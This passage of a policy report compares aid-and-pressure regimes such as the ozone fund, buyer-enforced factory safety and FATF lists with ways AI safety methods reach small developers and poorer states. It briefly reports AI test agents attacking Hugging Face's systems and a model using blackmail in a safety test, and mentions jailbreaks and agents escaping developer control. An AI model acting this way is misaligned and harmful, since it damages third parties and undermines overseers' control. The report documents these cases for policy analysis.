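The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports $4.5 billion in grants for 10,584 projects in 144 countries, an average of about $425,000 per project. In 2023 the parties agreed on the largest contribution so far, just under $1 billion, according to SAICM Knowledge. Part of it pays for replacing refrigerants that do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate.

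The treaty also puts pressure on countries that stay out. Article 4 bans members from trading CFCs with non-members and from importing non-members' products that contain CFCs. A country outside the treaty could therefore lose its supplier of CFCs and its foreign customers for refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the ban by showing that it was meeting the treaty's limits.

Members that miss their targets face milder treatment. The United Nations handbook on the treaty lists possible responses, starting with technical and financial assistance, followed by formal cautions and then suspension of rights under the treaty, including rights to trade and funding. A government that falls behind because it lacks engineers can therefore receive technical help before facing a penalty.

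Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and members have largely complied, with one large lapse. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although governments were reporting almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. The scientists could detect the rise because anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air.

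The ozone layer is recovering too. *Montreal Protocol*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, cites projections that it will return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over much of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

It is much harder to tell how much of this was due to the money. Countries became eligible for grants and escaped the trade ban at the same moment, so we can't separate the two motives by looking at when each country joined. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, which made the phase-out cheaper for everyone. The trade ban was a threat compared with what non-members could previously expect, but they could escape it by taking steps that other countries would largely pay for. Of the cases here, this one combined help and pressure at the lowest cost to the poorer side.

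### Safety committees that buyers enforced

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 people, most of them garment workers. The government responded by requiring factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers. Factory owners strongly resisted the law, and the state hardly enforced it.

In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) worked with 29 multinational clothing buyers that had promised to enforce labor law themselves. Their group, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, could suspend a factory from supplying any member. It had between 600 and 700 supplier factories and suspended 179 over its five and a half years, so owners had good reason to take the threat seriously.

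The trial covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. Boudreau randomly chose 41 to start the committee programme at once, while the other 43 waited. In the first group, the Alliance gave four members of each committee two days of training and an action plan template, then checked the factory's progress for six months by phone, email and visits. A factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence moved closer to suspension.

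Before the programme began, all but one of the factories that stayed in the study had a committee on paper. But one committee in ten had never met, and only 15 percent had ever carried out a risk assessment, which the law requires every three months. About five months later, that figure had risen to 56 percent in the factories in the programme but was still 15 percent in those waiting to join it.

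The buyers' own records were more favourable. Among 36 factories that had started the programme by the second visit, 13 committees had carried out no risk assessment, although the Alliance had recorded one for each of them. A couple of factories had falsified the document, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee.

Factories in the programme also did better on an assessor's on-site safety checklist. Visits to factory clinics fell by 15 to 16 percent, but that evidence is weaker because it comes from only 62 factories, and chance alone would produce a difference this large almost one time in ten.

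Officially recorded injuries rose slightly, mostly minor ones. Boudreau thinks workers had become more willing to report them. Anyone judging the programme by its injury register would have concluded that it made factories more dangerous. The health ministry could likewise receive more incident reports in the year after it trains its staff to file them. No workers died in the factories during the study, so it cannot show whether the committees prevent deaths.

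Wages, jobs and productivity did not measurably fall, and export prices did not rise. But the benefits went mainly to factories whose managers already met often with workers to discuss production. Compliance in these factories rose more than four times as much as in the rest. The badly managed factories hardly improved, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs for a time. Months after the intensive checks ended, factories in the programme still complied better than those outside it, but their lead on safety had become small enough that it could have been due to chance.

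Factories in both groups of the trial could lose their customers if they failed the Alliance's other programmes, so the trial did not compare pressure with no pressure. The treated factories also got training along with the extra checks. Boudreau cites a study of the clothing company Gap that comes closer to testing the threat itself. In that study, a failing audit grade improved a supplier's compliance when it came with the threat of fewer orders.

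### Public lists of failing countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an international body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It assesses how well countries meet these standards and publicly lists those that fall short, putting the most serious cases on a blacklist and less serious ones on a grey list.

The best-known explanation of why these lists matter comes from the political scientist Julia Morse, who first published it in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). Banks treat a listing as a warning about risk and move business elsewhere. In a talk at the UCLA International Institute, Morse said that listed countries face delayed payments and higher costs, though the list does not look especially coercive at first. In *The Bankers' Blacklist*, she writes that banks in the listed country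 then press their own government for new laws, and compliance improves greatly.

Most of the pressure therefore comes from banks that have made no demands. A bank in Frankfurt may drop its customers in a small island state simply to avoid paperwork, but the effect on the island's exporters is much like that of a sanction.

Early results in Case-Ruchala and Nance's (2021) *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* cast doubt on whether markets punish listed countries in the way Morse describes. If these results hold, governments may be complying for other reasons, such as embarrassment or the fear of losses that never come. The paper was a work in progress, so it gives reason for caution about the mechanism but does not refute it.

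In *The Money Laundry*, Sharman (2011) concludes that the standard policies against money laundering, though widely adopted, bring few benefits and high costs, and that the costs fall especially heavily on poor countries. Sharman observes that more countries have these policies than have armed forces, although a generation earlier none had a law against money laundering. To test the policies, Sharman tried to buy untraceable shell companies, which the global standards expressly forbid, and easily found sellers.

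Morse and Sharman disagree less than they seem to, because a new law and an active office to enforce it can really change what a state does without stopping a determined buyer. Sharman also made his purchases before most of the period since 2010 in which Morse finds improvement, so practice may have improved since then. Nobody has a reliable count of laundered money, so neither can show whether the lists reduced it.

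When the FATF toughened its treatment of states that fall short of its standards, banks offered less of the credit that exporters need to ship their goods, and this hurt growth in developing countries. A small country could therefore lose exports because it was listed, even if shell companies were still being sold there.

### Loans with conditions

For decades the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank have lent to governments on condition that they change their policies. At first the IMF asked for smaller budget and trade deficits. In the 1980s the World Bank began to require wider reforms, such as selling state companies. Many donor countries then made their own aid depend on whether a government was following its IMF or World Bank programme.

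Many studies have found that aid conditional on reform did little to bring reform about. One reason is that donors often pay even when the government doesn't reform. Suppose a government would lose $30 million by cutting a subsidy, and a donor offers $100 million in aid if it makes the cut. If the donor would certainly withhold the money otherwise, the government cuts the subsidy. But if the donor pays four times in five even when the subsidy stays, the government loses only $20 million in aid on average by keeping it. That is less than the $30 million it would lose by cutting the subsidy, so the subsidy stays.

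The economist Paul Collier described an extreme case in which Kenya promised the World Bank the same agricultural reform four times in 15 years and reversed it each time after receiving the aid. The Alliance's threats in Bangladesh were more believable because it could replace a suspended factory with another. A lender that withholds money from a poor country can't replace that country, and may harm the people it exists to help.

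Conditions do seem to work for some governments. In data on 68 countries from 1980 to 1999, IMF and World Bank loans and aid promoted fiscal reform, but the effect depended on how democratic the recipient was, possibly because aid does more to keep elected governments in power and they therefore have more to lose if it stops. These results concern budgets and may not apply to AI safety, since a government can cut its deficit by decree more easily than it can teach a ministry to test software.

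In the 2000s the lenders' own reviews concluded that programmes succeed when governments regard the reforms as their own (what lenders call "ownership"). Some donors have since tried what they call "new conditionality", in which donors and governments agree on the conditions through discussion. Devpolicy's *How new is 'new conditionality'?* (2017) examines this approach in three Pacific island states where donors fund an unusually large share of government spending. Discussion can improve conditions by drawing on what local officials know, but a finance minister whose budget depends on the donors may agree to conditions she doesn't intend to meet.

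### Where pressure helped, and what it cost

| Programme | Adoption on paper | Change in practice | Fewer harms | Cost to recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to textile plants | Recommendations went to every firm | Large, and partly lasting | Half as many defects; no accident figures | Managers' time |
| Nuclear peer reviews | Operators worldwide take part | Mostly hidden from outsiders | Unknown | Staff time |
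| Ozone fund and trade limits | Every UN member joined | CFC use has almost ended | Ozone layer recovering | Low for members; lost trade for any state that stayed out |
| Buyer-enforced committees | Nearly complete before the trial | Risk assessments at 56% against 15% | Probably fewer clinic visits | No measurable loss of pay or jobs; unhappier workers in badly run factories for a time |
| Money-laundering lists | Nearly every country has laws | Disputed | Unknown | Payment delays, higher costs, less trade credit |
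| Conditional loans | Governments often promise reform | Mixed, and dependent on local politics | Depends on the reform | Less control over policy; lost aid if the lender enforces the terms |

Help alone was enough where recipients stood to gain from the change once they understood it. The mill owners needed only information and patient support. Nuclear operators also gain from avoiding accidents, which may be why they accept reviews from people who cannot fine them. Because the reviews are secret, it is impossible to say how well they work.

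Pressure helped where the people who had to act were not the ones who would benefit. Bangladeshi factory owners saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining and, without pressure, would probably have left them idle. But the buyers asked for specific actions that an inspector could check, and they also sent trainers. The ozone treaty combined demands and help in a similar way. The money-laundering lists require much more of countries with few investigators, whose governments can pass a law far sooner than they can enforce it.

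Enforcement at the badly managed factories produced little safety and some discontent, because the factories could not do what the buyers wanted. Similar pressure on the health ministry could have the same result. A donor that wants the ministry to run an incident system should pay for the staff first, as the ozone treaty's members do when a country falls behind.

This kind of pressure also has to fall on whoever can fix the problem. The buyers threatened the factories, not the workers. For the chatbot, the pressure should usually fall on the vendor, which can retrain or replace the model, rather than on the ministry or its callers.

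### How AI differs

AI changes much faster than the technologies in these cases. Preventive maintenance of a loom was still worth doing nine years after the consultants taught it, and a factory that had replaced its CFCs had no more work to do on them. WANO visits a plant every four years, but a chatbot vendor might change the underlying model several times in that period. If a donor copied WANO's schedule, each review would be out of date well before the next. Skills such as writing test questions and reading the answers critically should stay useful longer than any particular list of questions.

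AI safety knowledge also differs in who owns it. The consultants in Mumbai taught practices that were already standard in American, European and Japanese factories. Nuclear operators can be frank with one another partly because a plant in Finland seldom competes for customers with one in South Korea, whereas leading AI companies compete for the same customers worldwide. A fund like the one for ozone could pay for licences, but only for methods whose owners were willing to sell them.

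The hardest difference to overcome is that AI has no agreed measure of safety. Inspectors can weigh CFCs or see whether a machine has its guard on, but a model's score on a safety test depends on who wrote the questions and in which language. The parties to an AI fund would therefore have trouble agreeing on what safety improvements they had paid for. They would also struggle to define the incremental cost of safety, because companies test their models for reliability and safety at the same time and might try to charge the fund for both.

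The problem is smaller for ordinary products. The ministry's chatbot takes 10,000 calls a day, so dangerous answers, unlike reactor accidents, would be frequent enough to count. If training and better instructions cut the share of dangerous answers from 2 to 1 percent, nurses who graded about 2,300 randomly chosen calls before the change and as many after it would have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. A catastrophe involving a frontier model is more like a reactor accident, so leaders could help other states guard against one for twenty years, see none, and still not know whether the help had worked.

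## How leading AI companies share safety methods with smaller developers

A small AI developer gets most of its outside safety help from companies that sell AI themselves, often including the maker of the model it builds on. These companies may compete with the developer, unlike the consultants who advised the Mumbai mills, who did not sell cloth. Much of the help AI companies offer is free to download. The rest goes mainly to other large companies and a few specialist testers.

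### What a small developer can get

Published safety policies are the easiest safety methods to obtain. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, describes how the company decides whether a model is safe to release. A small developer could copy its structure by listing the dangers, choosing a test for each and naming someone who can stop a launch. But a copy can go out of date with the original. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign pressing OpenAI to keep to its charitable mission, pointed out in September that the framework had not changed in 17 months, even though the framework requires a review at least once a year. OpenAI had announced a revision in August, after its own models broke into another company's systems.

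Companies also give away test tools and safety classifiers, which are models that read a message and judge whether it breaks a rule.

| Tool | What it does | Licence | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri (Anthropic, 2025) | One model holds test conversations with another, and a third grades them | MIT, with almost no conditions | Any that the models involved can handle |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI, 2025) | Checks messages against rules the developer writes | Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use | Many, with varying accuracy |
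| Llama Guard 3 (Meta, 2024) | Sorts messages into fixed categories of harm | Meta's own, with a list of banned uses | English and seven others, including Portuguese and Hindi |
| ShieldGemma (Google, 2024) | Estimates how likely a message is to break a safety rule | Google's own, with a list of banned uses | English |

Llama Guard 3 supports eight languages, none of them African. The licences also don't require anyone to update the tools. Two of the four are more than two years old, and people have found many new ways to trick models since they came out, though Meta has released a successor to its classifier. Figures on use are scarce. Download counts include automatic reinstallations and people who try a tool once, and companies seldom report how many small firms run their tools in a finished product.

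Some information about threats is public too, including OpenAI's reports on people who misuse its models.

Outside researchers can access some models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which four specialist organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. Few small developers could do this work. OpenAI has also offered researchers up to $1,000 in credits to query its models, less than 3 percent of what the Stanford team behind HELM paid for access.

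Direct help from a leading company's staff is the hardest to get. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch their own standards body by early 2027. The body would also support developers testing advanced models before release, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). This support would probably be more useful to a company training a frontier model than to one adapting another company's model.

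### Two free tools and a team of five

Suppose the developer in São Paulo now leads three other programmers and an agronomist. They have added a chat function to the crop disease app, and they worry that it will tell a farmer to use too much pesticide.

With gpt-oss-safeguard, they could write a page of rules, such as never recommending more than the dose on the label, and have the classifier check each answer before the farmer sees it. The smaller version runs on one GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory. At $500 a month, the GPU would cost $6,000 a year. The agronomist would also have to grade some examples. Grading 1,000 at two minutes each would take about 33 hours.

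Suppose the app gives 5,000 answers a day, 25 of them dangerous, and the classifier catches 90 percent of the dangerous answers but also blocks 2 percent of the safe ones. It would stop 22 or 23 dangerous answers a day and miss two or three. It would also block about 100 safe answers, so more than four in five blocked answers would be harmless.

The team might struggle even to measure these rates. A random sample of 1,000 answers would contain about five dangerous ones, too few to distinguish a classifier that catches 90 percent from one that catches 60 percent. Someone would have to write realistic dangerous examples. OpenAI also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better than this one. At two minutes each, labelling 30,000 examples would take the agronomist 1,000 hours.

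Petri would help the team look for faults they had not thought of. They would describe a situation in ordinary words, such as a farmer who has lost half his harvest and begs for a stronger mixture. One model would then play the farmer over several messages while another graded the app's replies. At $1 per conversation in model fees, running 100 situations three times each would cost $300. The grading model makes mistakes, so someone should also read the conversations, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes each.

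At $30 an hour for staff, the two tools would cost just under $9,000 in the first year, not counting the programmers' time to connect them to the app. The team would probably find the app's worst faults, but it would still lack a statistician, a security specialist and anyone who knows how DeepSeek trained the underlying model. If a fault was in that model, the team could rewrite the model's instructions or block more answers, but it might not be able to remove the cause.

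### Warnings among six companies

The most detailed warnings about new threats go to a much smaller group, the members of the Frontier Model Forum. Leading AI companies founded this non-profit in 2023 and fund it through their fees. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a March 2025 agreement under which members exchange information about attempts to break into or manipulate models, abilities that could cause large-scale harm, and flaws such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

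Six companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all for safety or security, such as detecting attacks and designing tests. Members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved their safeguards as a result, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The update doesn't give the number of warnings shared or flaws fixed, so outsiders have little basis for judging how well the arrangement works.

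A small developer could hardly join the Frontier Model Forum. In 2024, the criteria in its *Membership* included the ability to build or deploy frontier models at scale and a promise to fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. For membership purposes, its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model widely deployed for at least 12 months. The definition does not mention nationality, and a strong Chinese or French laboratory might meet it, but all six members are American or American-owned.

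Outsiders benefit indirectly. If Anthropic warns OpenAI about a jailbreak and OpenAI fixes its model, everyone who builds on that model is safer. The São Paulo team builds on a model from DeepSeek, which is not a member, so the team might not learn of the jailbreak until it becomes public. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, but will start with other frontier companies.

The company that most needs a warning may be outside the group. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform from which many small developers download models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in late June but realised its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face made it public. Hugging Face is not among the six companies, so the Forum's agreement would not have brought it a warning even if OpenAI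 had understood sooner.

A planned alternative would be open to more companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reported in August 2026 that a group of more than 120 organisations wanted to create a confidential exchange for reports of AI security incidents and near misses. The exchange could turn these reports into tests and detection rules that anyone could reuse, and no single vendor would control its findings. The draft covers both open and proprietary models, so the São Paulo team would have more to gain from it than from the Forum.

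### Why companies hold back

A company may want to keep a safety method from its competitors if customers will notice the improvement, as when a chatbot refuses fewer harmless questions. It may also worry that sharing the method would reveal how to make models more capable. Details can also help attackers, since criminals can use a list of working jailbreaks as easily as testers can.

Advising small developers takes staff time, even when a company has nothing to hide. If 1,000 developers each asked for an hour of advice, answering would take one engineer about half a working year. Companies also worry about liability. A licence can state that a free tool comes without a guarantee, but an engineer who tells a team that its app is ready to launch may share the blame if the app harms someone. The Frontier Model Forum says that companies share less when they expect regulators to use their disclosures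 against them, and it wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reports.

Some critics argue that these incentives lead companies to keep important safety research private, so that other laboratories waste months rediscovering it or train more powerful models without it. The evidence comes mostly from people who have worked at the companies. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of OpenAI's safety work went unpublished and that the company should release more. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some generative AI papers for six months, and former staff said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Anthropic researchers have said they are generally free to publish, but weigh the benefit against the effort and the risk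 of misuse.

Something similar seems to happen with self-driving cars. In interviews that Sandhaus and colleagues published in 2025, people who worked on the cars described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, which made their companies reluctant to share crash data.

Companies may leave some safety results unpublished because writing a paper takes weeks and many internal results are too minor to justify the time. Companies have also published findings that embarrassed them. In 2025, Anthropic reported that one of its own models had used blackmail in a test, and the report drew unflattering headlines.

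Another reply is that companies gain little by keeping methods that prevent catastrophes secret. Each customer bears only a tiny share of the risk that a model will cause a global disaster, so it will pay little extra for a model that reduces that risk. Companies should therefore be more willing to publish these methods than methods that make a product more reliable. However, the same method often does both. Customers will pay for training that keeps an agent within its permissions because it can prevent the agent from deleting their files, and the same training can prevent the agent from escaping its developer's control.

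The critics are probably right that companies withhold some useful safety research, but nobody outside them can say how much or why. A company could help settle this by publishing a yearly count of its finished safety studies, with a reason for each one it kept private. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) names universal AI safety practice as one of the company's five goals, and the count would be a good measure of progress towards it.

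### What competition law permits

Companies sometimes also cite competition law as a reason not to work together. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

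*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists forms of cooperation that could make AI safer, including joint testing, sharing incident reports, pooling computing power and agreeing to pause development. A pause is the hardest to defend under antitrust law, because competitors who agree to stop making something are restricting output. Felstead thinks most of the others would probably survive a challenge, but the fear of one may deter a cautious company. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, possibly for this reason.

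American law already offers some protection from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. The act does not cover agreements to restrict output. In 2015 Congress also exempted the sharing of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. The competition agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors would have helped too, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024.

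The issue became urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He wanted a narrow waiver from competition law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a joint slowdown could look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Within days, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had made such an agreement. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

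Ordinary safety cooperation appears much less risky. OpenAI's policy chief said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The competition lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room than the debate suggests. Officials seem to agree. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the acting head of the Justice Department's competition division as saying that any laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". The article also recommends as a model a 2014 government statement on cybersecurity, under which companies could share technical details of an attack with little legal risk if they left out prices, costs and business plans.

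These competition-law concerns apply to agreements between competitors. A company that decides on its own to publish a test suite has made no agreement. If it lends an engineer to the São Paulo team for a month, the two firms have an agreement, but it need not cover prices, output or release dates. Competition law may explain why a company is cautious about sharing with its largest rivals, but it is not a good reason to refuse to help a team of five.

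### Standards that large companies write

Small firms have more reason to worry that the large ones will use safety cooperation to shut them out. If a standard required a $500,000 outside audit, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.005 percent of it on the audit, while a company with $1 million would spend half. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies fear an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with a waiver "sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 2026) calls the request for a waiver a ruse.

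The companies reply that without shared standards, the most careful developer falls behind. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* cites the company's pause in training in September 2026 as an example, and says the pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position. Both sides have a point, so it matters a lot who helps write a standard and whom it covers. In October the White House and several leading companies released a voluntary commitment that sets out a path to self-regulation for frontier AI. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions open.

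A standard is generally acceptable under European competition guidelines if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use it on fair terms. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could meet these conditions by giving smaller developers seats and votes. If it charged for its tests, it could base the price on each developer's revenue.

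### The rules for small firms

The EU's AI Act makes several allowances for small and medium-sized firms, roughly those with fewer than 250 staff. For most violations, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small firm, the limit is the lower of the two, so one with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000. Small firms can also use a simpler form for the technical documents that the Act requires for high-risk systems, and pay lower fees for official checks.

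A small foreign firm gets fewer of these advantages. The Act gives small firms priority in regulatory sandboxes, where developers can test systems under a regulator's supervision, but only if the firms have an office or branch in the EU. A foreign firm that sells a high-risk system in the EU must also appoint a representative there. The São Paulo team's app is probably not high-risk, but it probably would be if the team added a feature that assessed farmers' creditworthiness.

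Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer who changes someone else's model takes on these duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the limit is 10²⁴. Eight modern GPUs running for a week would perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations, one five-hundredth of the limit, so the São Paulo team could retrain its model every week for years without reaching it.

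The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for model makers to show that they meet these duties. Its longest chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the most powerful models, and small companies that sign it can ask the EU's AI Office for support. California's 2025 law on frontier AI similarly applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

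Lighter duties keep small firms in the market, but they leave buyers with less evidence that the firms' products are safe. If an AI product advises someone to use too much pesticide, the overdose does as much harm whether the developer has five employees or thousands. Rules based on what a product can do, like most of those in the AI Act, address this risk better than rules based only on a company's size.

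### OpenAI's pledge to stop and assist

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

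The pledge would not help the São Paulo team, which is not trying to build AGI. It is also hard to apply. Felstead points out that OpenAI has not defined which projects count as safety-conscious. OpenAI could hardly estimate a rival's chances without seeing the rival's private plans, and several companies might each believe they were within two years of success. Competition law could also be an obstacle. OpenAI may decide on its own to stop competing, but it can assist a rival only if the rival agrees, and a court might see their arrangement as an agreement to restrict output.

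Sources disagree on whether the pledge in OpenAI's Charter still stands. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, two state attorneys general made the Charter a condition of not opposing the change. Delaware News (2025) announced that the new company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter as a description of those principles. But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that the pledge does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

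In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new list that omits the pledge. Altman writes instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts to solve safety problems before going further. Leaving the pledge out of a new document does not withdraw it, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the evidence does not establish Euronews's (2026) conclusion that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman also promised to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but the new list does not explain what happened to the pledge.

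In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission to confirm the pledge and describe any preparations for carrying it out. OpenAI's statement of 30 November on the future of AI doesn't mention the pledge and says developers must keep competing while they agree on common standards. The pledge is still part of a Charter that OpenAI told two states it would follow, but a safety-minded rival would be unwise to count on it.

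## What governments and international bodies offer, and on what terms

A health ministry that gets little help from AI companies can ask other governments or international bodies. The UN, China, the United States, the EU, a network of national AI safety institutes and a few regional hosts all offer help, mostly with using AI, such as computing power, courses and models. Safety testing is usually a small part. These offers differ in what the recipient gets, who decides, what it must do in return and what it would lose by leaving. Some depend on funding that has not yet been paid.

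### The United Nations

In *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, a September 2025 speech, António Guterres described three parts of the UN's plan: a dialogue among governments, a panel of 40 scientists, and help with building capacity. The dialogue would give every country a seat in discussions of AI for the first time.

The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Costa Rica's science minister and the head of the Partnership on AI led its work on safety. Their article, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, 2026), put attendance at 170 countries. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a debate on AI before, the Berliner Zeitung reported.

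For practical help, the ministry could turn to a UN-supported network for building AI capacity, which had 27 centres in five regions by November, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). Guterres has also proposed a global fund with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, three times the largest contribution governments have agreed for the ozone treaty's fund. Divided equally among roughly 130 developing countries, that would be $23 million each. But safety standards are only one of the needs Guterres listed in his speech, which also include computing power, data, research, education and training. If a tenth of the money went to safety, each country would get $2.3 million for safety, probably over several years. The ministry could hire testers and clinicians with that, but the fund has no named donors so far.

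On 23 November 2026 Guterres and Prime Minister Mottley of Barbados ended their summit in Bridgetown by asking states to develop a common framework for AI risks within a year. The framework would cover independent checks of advanced models and cross-border reports of serious incidents. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had told reporters beforehand that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation". According to Global Issues, he described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems. The summit produced no negotiated agreement, and the hosts' closing declaration contains no firm promise of money.

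Countries don't have to join such a framework and lose very little by leaving it, but they don't have to contribute to it either. The Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing, and Guterres leaves office this month, so his successor will be responsible for meeting the deadline. Countries also can't share incident reports unless someone collects them at home. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a mostly Chinese group of experts with a co-lead from Cambridge, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

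The United States is the UN track's most powerful critic. It strongly objected when the General Assembly voted overwhelmingly for the scientific panel in February (LexisNexis, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has the opposite complaint, that the UN's initiatives cannot lead to binding rules, and the evidence from Bridgetown better supports this view.

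### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Much of China's offer comes through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new intergovernmental body that will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, listed 37 members in August in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. In November, China's foreign ministry put the number of founding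 members at 38, Yicai reported.

The agreement takes effect only after three of the signatories ratify it, so these countries do not yet have a working organisation. China was the first to ratify, by a decision of its legislature on 6 November.

WAICO's mandate covers only civilian AI. Magliveras's article-by-article review of the agreement lists functions that include building capacity, matching members that need AI with members that supply it, supporting open-source work, and coordinating "governance rules and technical standards". The list includes no power to inspect anyone. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, had argued for a body of the same name that would harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. The signed agreement is easier for the ministry's country to accept, but it gives callers less protection.

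Each decision needs two-thirds of the members in attendance and, if possible, consensus. If they cannot agree, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and if all of them voted, 18 could carry a decision. That is fewer than half the membership, and China could be on the losing side. If only three states had ratified, two could meet and decide together. (Magliveras thinks one vote would then be enough, but two-thirds of two votes rounds up to two.)

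Members will pay yearly dues scaled to their contribution class in the Universal Postal Union, which has a separate class for the least developed countries. The Council, in which all members sit, can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. Any state may apply to join, and a member may leave on a year's notice once it has paid what it owes.

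The written rules are generous, but most of what members can expect to receive will come from China, which can decide alone how much to give. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with regional blocs such as the African Union and ASEAN (the Association of Southeast Asian Nations), and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to Caixin Global (2026). If China's 37 fellow members split all 5,000 places equally, each would get about 27 a year. The real share will be smaller because the pledge is to developing countries in general. The courses also cover AI broadly, and the pledge reserves no places for people who want to test chatbots.

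Recipients have mostly asked for things other than safety standards and expertise. At the Shanghai conference, Cambodia's prime minister wanted wider access to advanced models and computing power, and Kazakhstan's president offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia. Thailand's prime minister did raise a safety problem, asking for AI to help fight online fraud and human trafficking.
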